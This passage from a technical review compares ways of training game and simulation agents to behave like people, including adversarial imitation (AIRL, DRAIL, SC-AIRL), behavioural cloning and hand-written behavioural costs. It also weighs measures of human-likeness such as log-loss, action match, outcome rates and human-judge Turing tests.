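$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left[\log D - \log(1 - D)\right]$$

The part in brackets has the same form as AIRL's reward. The discriminator $D$ comes from a method called DRAIL. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from examples, because this gives the agent a smoother reward. Here too, a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent behave more like people. For comparison, Arimura and colleagues trained other agents with DRAIL from the start. The table gives action match on 95 human recordings that the agents had not trained on.

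| Training | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| DRAIL from the start | 35.5% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| Task reward, then DRAIL | 38.7% | 19.2% | 39.3% |

The agents trained only on the task reward almost never pressed the same buttons as people. Adding the discriminator brought the runner and the collector about as close to people as the agents that had used DRAIL throughout. The killer gained much less, even though the researchers gave the discriminator's reward the largest weight for this agent. They chose each weight to maximise action match, so the results describe agents tuned to resemble people rather than to balance resemblance with skill.

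Arimura and colleagues report that agents trained with DRAIL from the start lacked both competence and a distinct style. They think the style was missing because the human recordings don't separate clearly into runners, killers and collectors. Starting from a skilled agent preserved more of each style.

Kim and colleagues also combined a task reward with a discriminator's reward, and their AIRL agents matched people less often than behavioural clones did. The Mario study had no clones, so it shows that an adversarial reward can make a skilled agent more human-like, but not that it does this better than copying. Arimura and colleagues claim human-likeness only for individual actions, and point out that exact matching gives no credit for a different but equally plausible button press.

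### Ruling out unnatural motion by hand

All of these methods need human recordings. If there are none, a designer can still write down what people don't do and charge the agent for it:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,c(s,a)$$

The *behavioural cost* $c$ might be 1 whenever a character reverses the direction of its gaze twice within a fifth of a second, and 0 otherwise. The agent can still shake its view, but only when the benefit outweighs this cost. Guo and colleagues cite a method by Ho and colleagues that discourages spinning and shaking in 3D games, and one by Fujii and colleagues that penalises actions identified as non-human. They consider such methods effective but laborious, because someone has to write the rules. Designers can also enforce a rule outright. For example, Guo and colleagues mention delaying an agent's actions in real-time strategy games so that it can't react faster than a person.

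In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) lists three foundations of human-likeness: the body's physical limits, psychology, and social convention. Behavioural costs suit the first best, because it is fairly easy to specify how fast a wrist can turn but much harder to write a rule for when someone gets impatient and steps into the road. The same difficulty applies to the pedestrian in the CARLA driving simulator, whose designers wrote separate reward terms for realistic walking. Rules also cover only the oddities that their author thought of. For example, a rule against shaking would not have stopped the robot hand from pressing the door handle with its back.

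### Limits that are too tight or too loose

Critics of this approach can object that the limit itself caps the agent's skill. Under the penalty method, suppose people choose an action with probability $p$ and all the alternatives are equally good. The agent will choose that action half the time only if it is better by

$$\lambda \ln \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, an action that people take once in 1,000 decisions has to be worth 6.9 more than the others. If the clone gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it, however good it is. In Diplomacy, the search considered at most 30 likely actions per player, so it couldn't find an excellent order that the clone rated very unlikely.

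A vocabulary of movements depends just as heavily on the demonstrations. Guo and colleagues retrained MAQ on a quarter of the demonstrations. The hand opened the door in 48% of trials after training on a random quarter, but in 3% after training on the quarter with the lowest rewards. All of the demonstrations had succeeded, so even a successful demonstration may not contain the movements an agent needs to learn the task. In hammering, success was higher with the lowest-reward quarter (51%) than with a random one (23%).

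The limit can also be too loose to prevent behaviour that no person would show. The penalty applies to one decision at a time, but small shifts add up over many decisions. Over 45 choices between A and B, people would pick B about 18 times, while an agent with $\lambda = 1$ would pick it about 29 times. That difference would be easy to notice, even though no single choice is unusual.

This is a particular concern when the limit restricts which actions the agent can take but not how often it takes them. Jacob and colleagues' searches without a penalty were also limited to actions that were likely under the clone, yet they were much worse than the clone at predicting what people did. Nothing in the reinforcement learning used by MAQ and HiMAQ encourages the agent to use each movement as often as people do, so an agent could combine human movements into a plan that no person would follow. Short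 manipulation tasks leave little room for this, but a long strategy game would leave a great deal.

The penalty method also shares cloning's weakness in unfamiliar situations, because the penalty keeps the agent close to the clone's guesses about what a person would do. The task reward may still help the agent return to safety, though not necessarily the way a person would.

How tight the limit should be depends on whom the agent is meant to resemble. In chess, the best setting for predicting the moves of 1900-rated players gave the clone less influence than the best setting for players rated 1100 or 1500. The best setting for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players slightly less well than the clone alone did.

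## Which measure of resemblance should decide

Advocates of cloning and adversarial training disagree partly about what to measure. The case for cloning rests mainly on how well an agent predicts recorded decisions, and the case for adversarial training on what happens when the agent acts by itself. On the highway, Kim and colleagues' clones predicted the students' decisions far better than the AIRL agents did, but the AIRL agents' crash rates were closer to the students'.

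### The right keys at the wrong moments

Kim and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on *time to collision*, which is the distance to a car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second is two seconds from a collision. The highway version of the rule has 43 numbers, compared with 1,605 in the clone's network. Three are thresholds, and the other 40 form a table giving the probabilities of five actions in each of eight kinds of situation. The researchers designed this structure by hand, but the probabilities appear to come from the recordings.

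| | Crossing, clone | Crossing, rule | Highway, clone | Highway, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action match | 0.689 | 0.485 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Log-loss | 0.948 | 1.170 | 0.617 | 0.674 |
| Action-rate deviation | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Outcome gap | 0.190 | 0.514 | 0.141 | 0.146 |

In the crossing game, the rule pressed each key about as often as people did, but a car hit it in 99.5% of rounds. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. When Kim and colleagues ran a version fitted to all of the recordings, its rates of standing still and going forward were within one percentage point of people's on average, but its success rate still differed from theirs by 56 points.

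A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person waits two seconds for a car to pass, which the game records as 20 decisions to stand still, and then steps out. An agent that ignores the car and steps out at random, with a probability of 1 in 21 at each step, has the correct action rates. Standing still is always its favourite action, so it matches 20 of the person's 21 decisions, or 95%. Its log-loss averages 0.19, compared with 1.61 for guessing among five actions. But the probability that it steps out before the car has passed is

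$$1 - \left(\frac{20}{21}\right)^{20} \approx 0.62$$

The most important decision is one of 21, so it has little effect on the averages. The rule may have failed for a similar reason, because it sorts situations too coarsely to separate every safe moment from every dangerous one. Researchers can guard against this by scoring the decisions to step out separately, or by summing log-loss over the whole round. The random agent's total is 4.0, while an agent that always waits for the car and then goes scores 0.

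Frequent, easy decisions inflate action match even more on the highway, where people mostly did nothing. The rule tied with the clones for the best match, probably because it favoured doing nothing in almost every situation, and its action rates were closer to people's than any other agent's. Yet in how often it cleared the road and how often it crashed, it differed from people about as much as an agent that crashed every time would.

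One remedy is to calculate the match for each action separately and average the results. A driver who never touches the keyboard then scores 100% for doing nothing and 0% for each of the other four actions, an average of 20%. Log-loss also separates the clones from the rule, though not by much. The rule's improvement over always predicting the group's average action rates is roughly 60% of the clones' improvement.

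Action match also ignores how often the agent would do something other than its most likely action. Suppose a person in a certain situation steps out 60% of the time and waits 40% of the time. An agent with the same probabilities scores 60%, because its most likely action is to step out, but so does an agent that always steps out. Log-loss is 0.67 for the first agent and infinite for the second, so it better measures how well an agent predicts decisions.

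### Matching how the round ends

Success and collision rates expose failures like the rule's, but very different behaviour can produce the same rates. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start of each round to decide whether to cross flawlessly or walk into the first car it sees. Its success rate will match that of a person who crosses safely half the time, although the agent never behaves like that person.

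Comparing outcomes is especially uninformative when one outcome is rare. Kim and colleagues also tested Option-GAIL, a version of GAIL that switches between several policies. On the highway, where the students seldom cleared the road, Option-GAIL matched only 17.2% of their decisions, but its outcome gap was 0.147, almost the same as the clones' 0.141.

Researchers should report the signed difference in outcomes as well as the size of the gap, because the size alone doesn't show whether agents succeed more or less often than people. The crossing clones' gap was 0.190 when they chose actions according to their probabilities and 0.211 when they always took their most probable action, but they succeeded less often than people in the first case and more often in the second. A traffic engineer would need to know whether the simulated pedestrians were too reckless or too careful.

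### Asking people to choose

Human judges can notice things that no one thought to measure. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, asked judges to watch pairs of videos from a commercial 3D video game and pick the one more likely to show a human player. In each video, a character ran to one of 16 possible goals. The team had used reinforcement learning to train two agents to do this quickly. The "symbolic" agent received a short list of numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal, and the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

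The researchers ran two studies with 30 judges each. Each judge saw ten pairs of videos, six of which showed a person in one video and an agent in the other. Judges picked the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one, so both agents were fairly easy to spot.

The other four pairs showed the two agents against each other. Judges chose the hybrid agent as more human-like 78% of the time in one study and 62% in the other, even though judges spotted it more easily than the other agent when each was paired with a person. This reversal may be partly chance, since different judges saw different clips in the two studies. Still, as with the robot hand, an agent's win rate depends on what it is compared with.

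In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tried to build an agent that would pass as human in the same game. They saw that the earlier agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They started from the hybrid agent's design, penalised each of these faults and gave the agent finer control over its turns. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so differences in skill can't explain the results.

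| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Penalised for unnatural movement | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

Each judge saw six pairs of a person and an agent. A typical judge was right about five of the six with the older agents and three of the six with the new one. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the confidence interval includes 0.5, the level of guessing, and only the new agent passed.

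This is good evidence that the penalties made the agent look more human in those clips. However, every judge in a study saw the same six pairs. More judges make the verdict on those clips more precise, but six clips are still a small sample of the agent's behaviour. The new agent also wasn't trained on recordings of people, and the study didn't test whether it would choose the same route as any particular player. An agent can pass such a test and still be a poor model of a person's decisions.

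Milani and colleagues also analysed 395 of the judges' explanations. The judges most often mentioned smooth movement, responsiveness to the surroundings and whether the character seemed to be heading for a goal. How people interpret these cues depends on what they expect of machines. Judges who were usually right tended to describe the human as smoother, while those who were often wrong were more likely to take smoothness as a sign of a machine. Familiarity with games did not predict accuracy. Confidence was not a reliable guide either. Judges were about as certain when comparing a person with the new agent as with the symbolic one, but they were much less accurate with the new agent.

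The judges also interpreted the question in different ways. Milani and colleagues had asked which video showed someone navigating as a human would in the real world. One judge rejected a character because such a long jump would have hurt a real person. Another thought a character was human because it bumped into a wall, as a distracted player might. Of 53 explanations that the researchers checked for this difference, 11 were clearly about how people play games, two were about real movement, and 40 could have been about either. A study should therefore tell judges whether to look for a character that moves like a real person or one that moves as if a person were playing it.

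### Can a classifier replace the judges?

Since human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to tell people from agents. Some used the character's position, and others used video or a picture of the character's path. Their accuracy on new recordings ranged from 58.3% to 85.0%. Most judges had correctly identified the human in every pair of a person and an agent, so each classifier agreed with the majority as often as it was correct.

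When both videos showed agents, all six classifiers were poor at predicting which one judges would find more human-like, and some tended to rank the agents in the opposite order. One of the two most accurate classifiers had a design typical of the discriminators in adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator can therefore be good at spotting agents but poor at recognising which of two agents is more human-like.

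An AIRL agent that fools its discriminator may therefore still not fool a person. However, AIRL keeps retraining its discriminator, whereas these classifiers were fixed. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers directly as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit a fixed classifier's weaknesses.

### Several measures of the same bots

In *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) combined three kinds of measurement. They recorded a total of 48.6 hours of play by 28 people in a shooting game where two attackers try to plant a bomb and two defenders try to stop them. They trained six clones of different sizes, labelled A to F, and let each one control all four players until they had four hours of play per side.

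First, they compared the distributions of quantities such as movement speed, shots fired and kills per round, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A value of 0 means that the bots' distribution is identical to the people's. These are the results for three of the clones when attacking:

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of round | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| Movement speed | 0.050 | 0.545 | 0.303 |
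| Shots fired | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Kills | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Attempts to plant the bomb | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

Clone D was closest to people on more of these quantities than any other clone, and the researchers judged it the best overall. But its speed was among the least human-like of the six. The clones generally moved faster than people, and a player facing D might notice its pace before its realistic number of kills. Ranking the clones by how many quantities each one matches best hides a large failure on a single quantity, so researchers should report all the results.

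Heat maps show how much time players spend in each part of the map. In defence, D's heat maps were the closest to people's on all three distance measures, but in attack, B's were closer on two of the three. Justesen and colleagues base their conclusion that the bots play in a human-like way on the final step, a questionnaire about how believable the bots looked in video recordings.

The distributions and heat maps show little about timing. A bot could fire the right number of shots in a round, but all at a wall. The comparison also used recordings the clones had trained on, so it doesn't show how closely the clones resemble other players.

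### One person, the average person or a range of people

Justesen and colleagues compared their bots with all 28 players as a group, while Kim and colleagues compared each agent with the one person it had learned from. The two methods can give opposite answers about which agent is more human-like.

Suppose Anna steps out in front of slow cars 90% of the time and Ben 10% of the time. Each meets ten slow cars. The table compares three ways to simulate the pair, with log-loss measured on Anna's and Ben's own decisions.

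| Simulation | Anna's agent steps out | Ben's agent steps out | Total | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful copy of each person | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Two copies of the average person | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.69 |
| Faithful copies, swapped | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2.08 |

All three simulations produce the correct total. The two average pedestrians resemble neither Anna nor Ben, and their simulation includes nobody very cautious or very reckless. The swapped copies have the worst log-loss because each is used to predict the wrong person. But for an engineer who only needs a realistic mixture of pedestrians, they are as good as the faithful copies and much better than the average pair.

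Real players also differ from one another. In the crossing game, one might go forward on 34% of steps and another on 59%. An average can hide errors about individual players. Clones that always took their most probable action had an average success rate only 7.5 points above the players' average, but the gap for individual players averaged 21.1 points. About 12 points of that gap could be chance, and the rest comes from real errors in both directions, which partly cancel when success rates are averaged across players.

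A single behavioural cloning or AIRL model trained on everyone's recordings may behave like an average pedestrian, unless the state contains enough information to distinguish different kinds of people. Researchers who want to reproduce a range of people can train a model for each person, as Kim and colleagues did, or give the network a description of the person. They should then compare the spread of behaviour across agents with the spread across people, as well as the averages.

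### Choosing the measure for the job

The right measure depends on whom the agent has to resemble, and what someone will use it for:

| Use | Whom to resemble | Most important measure |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how one person decides | That person | Log-loss on new decisions |
| Taking over for a player who loses connection | That person | Log-loss, then rollouts |
| Testing automated cars | The range of road users | Signed collision rates and the spread of behaviour in rollouts |
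| Creating believable game characters | People as players imagine them | Judgements from players |

For a psychologist, the clones' better log-loss on the highway should therefore count for more than the AIRL agents' more human-like crash rates. For someone testing an automated car, the crash rates matter more, although a simulated driver that crashes at the right rate for the wrong reasons could still give misleading results when the road changes. In the crossing game, the clones were closer to people than the AIRL agents were, both in predicting decisions and in rollouts, so it is stronger evidence than the highway that AIRL can resemble people less than cloning does.

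A study that claims an agent is human-like should report at least the following:

- Log-loss on decisions from rounds that the agent did not train on. If the study also gives action match, it should include the score for always choosing the most common action, and separate scores for rare but important actions.
- Rollout measures that cover timing and movement as well as action rates, such as how long the agent waits before stepping out.
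- Success and failure rates for both people and agents, with the sign of the difference.
- Judgements from people who know what kind of human-likeness they are judging, based on many randomly chosen clips.
- The same measurements between humans. Kim and colleagues' figure for chance implies that two sets of eight rounds by the same player would differ in success rate by roughly 17 points on average, even if the player's habits stayed the same. Comparing different players with each other would show how much people vary, and whether an agent falls within that range.

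## Why AIRL departs from the people it learns from

If AIRL could learn any score, had unlimited demonstrations and trained perfectly, its agents would choose each action exactly as often as people do. In the crossing game, Kim and colleagues' AIRL agents matched only 54.9% of people's decisions, so some of those conditions must not have been met.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to AIRL's assumption that people plan over the whole future. The difference could also arise because AIRL allows agents to omit some of what people do, or because of ordinary problems in training. All three explanations could be true. There is direct evidence that training left the agents far too certain of their choices. The evidence that people's limited foresight explains the difference is weaker, although that explanation is more interesting.

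### Looking further ahead than people do

People don't seem to plan over the whole future. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which models limited to planning a few steps ahead predicted people's choices better than models without that limit. In other experiments, people planned less far ahead under time pressure.

Suppose a pedestrian thinks only about the lane in front of her and often gets stuck between two lanes of traffic. An algorithm might correctly infer that she wants to cross without being hit. If its agent then plans for the whole road, it will avoid getting stuck, so it won't cross the way she does.

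To bring limited foresight into AIRL, Kim and colleagues developed state-conditional AIRL (SC-AIRL). It trains several policies that differ in how far ahead they count rewards directly, then learns which to rely on in each situation:

1. The researchers choose a set of depths. In the crossing game these are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. On the highway they are 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.
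2. Each depth has its own policy and its own *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. All the policies share one learned reward, without a shaping term.
3. In each training round, every policy plays in the simulator. The discriminator then learns to tell people's steps from those of an equal mixture of the policies.
4. Reinforcement learning updates each policy. A policy of depth $h$ gets direct credit for the rewards of the next $h$ steps and relies on its critic for everything after that.
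5. Once this training ends, the policies stay fixed. Another network, the *router*, learns to give each depth a weight based on the state. Its training makes people's recorded actions as probable as possible under the weighted average of the policies.

For example, suppose that near a car the two-step policy waits with probability 0.8 and the ten-step policy with probability 0.2. If the router gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the agent waits with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

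The researchers compared SC-AIRL with two simpler versions built from the same policies. One always uses the depth that best predicted the training decisions, which was 5 steps in the crossing game and 12 on the highway. The other mixes the depths but keeps the weights fixed within each round.

| Agent | Crossing, action match | Crossing, log-loss | Highway, action match | Highway, log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
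| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.629 | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 2.11 | 0.654 | 2.68 |
| Depths mixed per round | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.675 | 1.74 |
| Depths mixed per state (SC-AIRL) | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.718 | 1.51 |

In both games, each version resembled people more closely than the one above it. SC-AIRL agents also hesitated more like people, standing still 4.9 percentage points less often than the players, compared with 15.5 points less often for standard AIRL agents. Behavioural cloning still predicted people's decisions better than SC-AIRL did.

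The policies' behaviour near cars somewhat supports the foresight explanation. When a car was in a neighbouring square, people waited on 36% of decisions and stepped back or sideways on 7%. The policies with depths of two and three steps waited 35% to 42% of the time and stepped back or sideways about 5% of the time. Those with depths of five and ten steps waited 22% to 25% of the time and stepped back or sideways 16% to 23% of the time. The policies with less depth acted more like people in these situations, although the five-step policy predicted people's decisions best overall.

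### Is the improvement due to foresight?

In theory, AIRL doesn't need to model people's foresight correctly. An unrestricted reward can account for short-sightedness, because any pattern of choices is soft-optimal for the reward $\log \pi_{\text{human}}$. Planning can matter only if AIRL fails to learn such a reward.

With no shaping term, SC-AIRL's reward should rank the actions in a state roughly by how often people choose them, but it didn't. In six of the ten groups of situations mentioned earlier, people stood still more often than they went forward, yet the learned reward was higher for going forward in all ten. The reward network may have been too small, since its hidden layers had 8 units compared with 32 in the clone. Because the reward didn't reflect people's habits, a difference in planning could still change what the agent did.

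It is less clear that depth in SC-AIRL means foresight. Each policy learns from an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the critic's estimate, $\delta$ is how much better a step turned out than the critic estimated, and $\lambda = 0.95$ makes later steps count for less. Even a two-step policy accounts for distant rewards, because the critic's estimate of the next state includes them. Depth determines how much a policy learns from rewards it received and how much from the critic. Kim and colleagues note that if the critic were exactly right, every depth would give the same estimate on average. A shallow policy is therefore short-sighted only to the extent that its critic is wrong.

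Standard AIRL doesn't give actions full credit for distant rewards either. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the direct credit an action gets for a later reward halves with about every 11 steps between them.

The highway results allow a closer look at where the improvement came from. These figures come from a single training run, from which Kim and colleagues tested several intermediate versions.

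| Agent | Action match | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.624 | 4.385 |
| AIRL without shaping | 0.646 | 4.375 |
| One fixed depth | 0.651 | 2.692 |
| Four depths, equal weights | 0.688 | 1.534 |
| Four depths, fitted weights, same in every state | 0.694 | 1.506 |
| Four depths, weights from the router | 0.720 | 1.442 |

Removing the shaping term raised action match by 2.2 points. Then switching to a single limited depth added only 0.5 points, although log-loss improved a great deal. In the crossing game, by contrast, removing shaping made little difference (0.544 to 0.551 in the one run with both versions), while the single-depth policy reached 0.607. But that policy also trained against a different discriminator, which compared people with a mixture of four policies, so the gain may not come from limited depth alone.

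The largest single gain in action match on the highway came from averaging four policies with equal weights. Averaging helps even if none of the policies plans like a person, because it makes confident mistakes less extreme. If three policies give an action almost no probability and the fourth gives it 0.4, the average is 0.1. The log-loss for that action is then 2.3, whereas any of the first three policies alone might have had a loss of 10 or 20. Showing that depth matters would require SC-AIRL to beat an average of four standard AIRL policies trained from different random starting points, but the baselines did not include one.

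The remaining 3.2 points, a third of the total improvement in action match, came from fitting the weights to people's actions. This is a limited form of behavioural cloning, because the router learns to predict what people did but can only choose among mixtures of the four policies. Like a behavioural clone, it also overfits. When Kim and colleagues trained the crossing router for 10,000 steps instead of 500, it fitted the training data better but its log-loss on new maps rose from 1.58 to 2.20.

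Most of the router's contribution came from varying the weights with the state, which added 2.6 points over the best fixed weights. The earlier comparison between mixing per round and mixing per state makes this benefit look larger because, in this run, the version with weights fixed within each round matched only 67.4% of decisions, fewer than equal weights did.

The task reward could also explain the gains from limited depth. In the crossing game, every AIRL agent received a penalty of 10, 50 or 100 for a collision, depending on the car's colour, and a reward of up to 100 for getting across, depending on the time left. The researchers rescaled the learned reward before adding these amounts. If that made it about 1 per step, as such rescaling usually does, one collision could outweigh dozens of steps of learned reward. Standard AIRL gives an action 54% of the direct credit for a collision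 ten steps later, whereas a five-step policy gives it none. Limiting the depth might therefore make agents more human-like by weakening the task reward's influence. A comparison without the task reward could settle this.

Kim and colleagues also examined whether the inferred depth reflects something about the person. Near a car, the router shifted towards shallower policies in the crossing game and deeper ones on the highway. After controlling for task scores, this change in depth correlated with motor impulsivity at 0.42 on the highway (p = 0.003). The correlation in the crossing game was −0.25, which also suggests a larger shift in more impulsive players, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The highway measure was also unstable, correlating at only about 0.2 between training runs.

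Among crossing players, the more anxious had less variable inferred depths (a correlation of −0.30). However, Kim and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.24, when they simulated players whose mix of depths never responded to the situation. The inferred depth may contain information about individuals, but these correlations are weak evidence that it measures how far ahead they plan.

SC-AIRL clearly resembles people more closely than standard AIRL does, but it is uncertain whether limited foresight is the reason. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes, which would be a much more direct test.

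### Dropping part of what people do

AIRL can also depart from people because it penalises different errors than cloning does. In the earlier example of drivers swerving around an obstacle, if the policy is limited to a single bell curve, cloning produces a wide curve centred on the obstacle, while AIRL produces a narrow curve on one side.

For example, suppose the obstacle is at position 0, and half the drivers steer to around −1 and half to around +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each side. The wide curve then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, and the narrow one has a standard deviation of 0.1.

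| Agent | Forward divergence (cloning) | Reverse divergence (AIRL) | Within 0.5 of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve around 0 | 1.6 | 18 | 38% |
| Narrow curve around +1 | 99 | 0.69 | less than one in a million |

The narrow curve leaves out half of what people do, yet its reverse divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69. Any single run looks like human driving, but a simulation full of these agents would never show a car passing on the other side. An agent that follows the wide curve passes on both sides but often drives into the obstacle. If the policy could represent two separate peaks, both methods could copy the drivers accurately.

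In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) suggest that this asymmetry may be a particular problem with human demonstrations. They trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated bodies and a robot hand, varying over 50 design choices. AIRL's reward was the best choice when the demonstrator was a program, but with human demonstrations the best was $-\ln(1-D)$, which they give as GAIL's original reward.

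That reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds ln 2 however poorly the agent matches a person, while the reverse divergence has no upper limit. Orsini and colleagues suspect that having a limit helps when an exact match is impossible. But they had human demonstrations for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering in a nail, and they measured task scores, not resemblance to people.

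This explanation fits the crossing game less well, because a policy with only five actions doesn't have to choose between two human habits. Dropping an action that people take 5% of the time would still raise the reverse divergence by only −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05. But if this tolerance for dropped actions were the main problem, GAIL, which uses a symmetric divergence, should have come closer to people than AIRL did. GAIL instead matched fewer human decisions than AIRL in both games, although tuning problems may have contributed. The steering example therefore shows a risk for policies with a restricted shape, but there is little evidence that this problem caused the departures in these games.

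### Policies that leave almost nothing to chance

AIRL's log-loss shows that the agents sometimes gave people's actions almost no probability. One likely contributor is too little reward for varied behaviour. In the ideal version of AIRL, the $-\log \pi$ term has a weight of exactly 1. With the ideal score and a single decision, a weight of $w$ leads to

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a|s)^{1/w}$$

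Consider again the person who stands still, steps back and goes ahead with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Weight $w$ | Stand still | Step back | Go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 4 in a million | 4 in a billion |

Kim and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a weight of 0.01 on a bonus for varied behaviour. In the training loop they describe for SC-AIRL, the agent receives the learned reward without the $-\log \pi$ term, so this bonus is the main thing that keeps its choices varied. The weight isn't directly comparable with $w$, because they also rescale the reward and PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. Still, near-certain choices are unsurprising with a weight this small.

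Once an action becomes very unlikely, reinforcement learning may never restore it, because the agent learns mainly from actions it tries. The discriminator might reward that action highly, but the agent has to take it to receive the reward. Over each crossing agent's 10 million practice steps, an action with a one-in-a-billion probability at each step has about a 1% chance of coming up even once.

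Reducing the entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, can also distort planning. With the bonus at full weight, every state has a soft value of zero under the ideal score, so the agent gains nothing by choosing where to go. Without the bonus, the reward at each step is the logarithm of the person's probability of taking that action. On an empty road, where people go forward 95% of the time, going forward gives a reward of −0.05. Facing an approaching car, where people are evenly split between two actions, either action gives −0.69. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid situations in which people are undecided, and to finish sooner. An ideal discriminator would partly counteract this by adding reward in the states that the agent neglects.

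The evidence for excessive certainty is strong, because log-loss measures it directly, but the evidence for its cause is less complete. A low bonus weight can't be the whole explanation, because the single-depth policies in SC-AIRL trained with the same weight as standard AIRL and had a log-loss of 2.11 in the crossing game, compared with 15.67 for standard AIRL. The researchers also didn't report a test in which they varied the weight for AIRL. Near-certainty alone doesn't explain why an agent favours the wrong action either, since standing still remains the most likely action at every weight in the table above.

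### Rewards that depend on how long a run lasts

Adversarial rewards can influence how long a run lasts, regardless of how human the behaviour is. In the earlier traffic study, simulated drivers left the track at once when their rewards were negative. If the discriminator can't tell the agent from people, it gives $D = 0.5$ at every step. The reward $-\ln(1-D)$ is then +0.69 per step, so the agent earns 69 in a 100-step run and 14 in a 20-step run. The alternative $\ln D$ is −0.69 per step, so the shorter run scores higher by the same amount. AIRL's reward is the sum of these two expressions and can have either sign.

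In five of the ten tasks in Orsini and colleagues' experiments, runs varied in length and tended to last longer when the agent behaved better. For example, a run ended early if a simulated walker fell over. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks. This advantage disappeared when the researchers added an *absorbing state*, an extra state that represents the time after a run has ended and that the discriminator can also score. Much of the earlier success had come from a bonus for staying upright rather than from successful imitation.

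This is good evidence that the sign of the reward can change behaviour. A negative reward might help explain why AIRL pedestrians wait too little, since each pause would lower their total reward. But no experiment has isolated this effect in the crossing game, where the rescaling and the task reward both alter that total.

### Discriminators that pick up the wrong differences

An agent can learn only from the differences between itself and people that its discriminator detects. If the discriminator is too weak, the agent can fool it without behaving like a person. On the highway, Kim and colleagues' Option-GAIL agents matched only 17% of people's decisions. Yet in one training run, the agents' discriminators typically finished with 54.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Those discriminators received only the state, not the action, and shared eight hidden units among four policies. Ordinary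 GAIL's discriminators reached 65.6%, and its agents matched 61% of decisions.

A discriminator that is too powerful can instead memorise quirks of the recordings and reward the agent for reproducing them. Orsini and colleagues found that learning from people worked better with smaller discriminators, slower discriminator training and stronger *regularisation* (techniques that discourage memorisation). They infer that the quirks of human demonstrations are easier to memorise than those of a program's demonstrations.

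People also behave in ways that AIRL's model of a demonstrator doesn't capture. They may pause to think, which makes doing nothing by far the most common action in a state even though the important choice comes next. Their next move can depend on what happened several steps earlier, which the current state may not record. In the robot-hand tasks, the 200-step limit kept agents from matching slower people's movements one for one.

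This may be why the discriminator worked better with human demonstrations when it was given only states. With demonstrations from programs, including actions usually helped. Removing actions from the discriminator's input may help an agent reach the same positions as a person, but it also removes any direct pressure to make the same movements.

Starting adversarial training from a cloned policy does not reliably avoid these problems. Orsini and colleagues found that the policy usually got worse early in training, because the discriminator and critic started from random settings, and that the eventual benefit was very small in most environments. These results again concern task scores, but they show that adversarial training can undo what the policy learned from cloning before it provides a useful signal.

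### Putting cloning back into AIRL

One remedy is to keep a cloning term throughout training. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, train the policy on a weighted combination of the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{AIRL}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{cloning}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is AIRL's policy loss, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the behavioural cloning loss. Values in between let the agent train in the simulator while penalising it for giving the demonstrator's recorded actions a low probability.

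The researchers compared Hybrid-AIRL with AIRL on three simple control tasks with few actions, using trained programs as demonstrators, and on two-player poker, using recorded games between people. They measured agreement as the percentage of states in which the policy chose the demonstrator's action. Hybrid-AIRL reached high agreement sooner than AIRL and matched the demonstrators more closely throughout training. In one control task, a cloning weight of only about 0.1 greatly improved the score.

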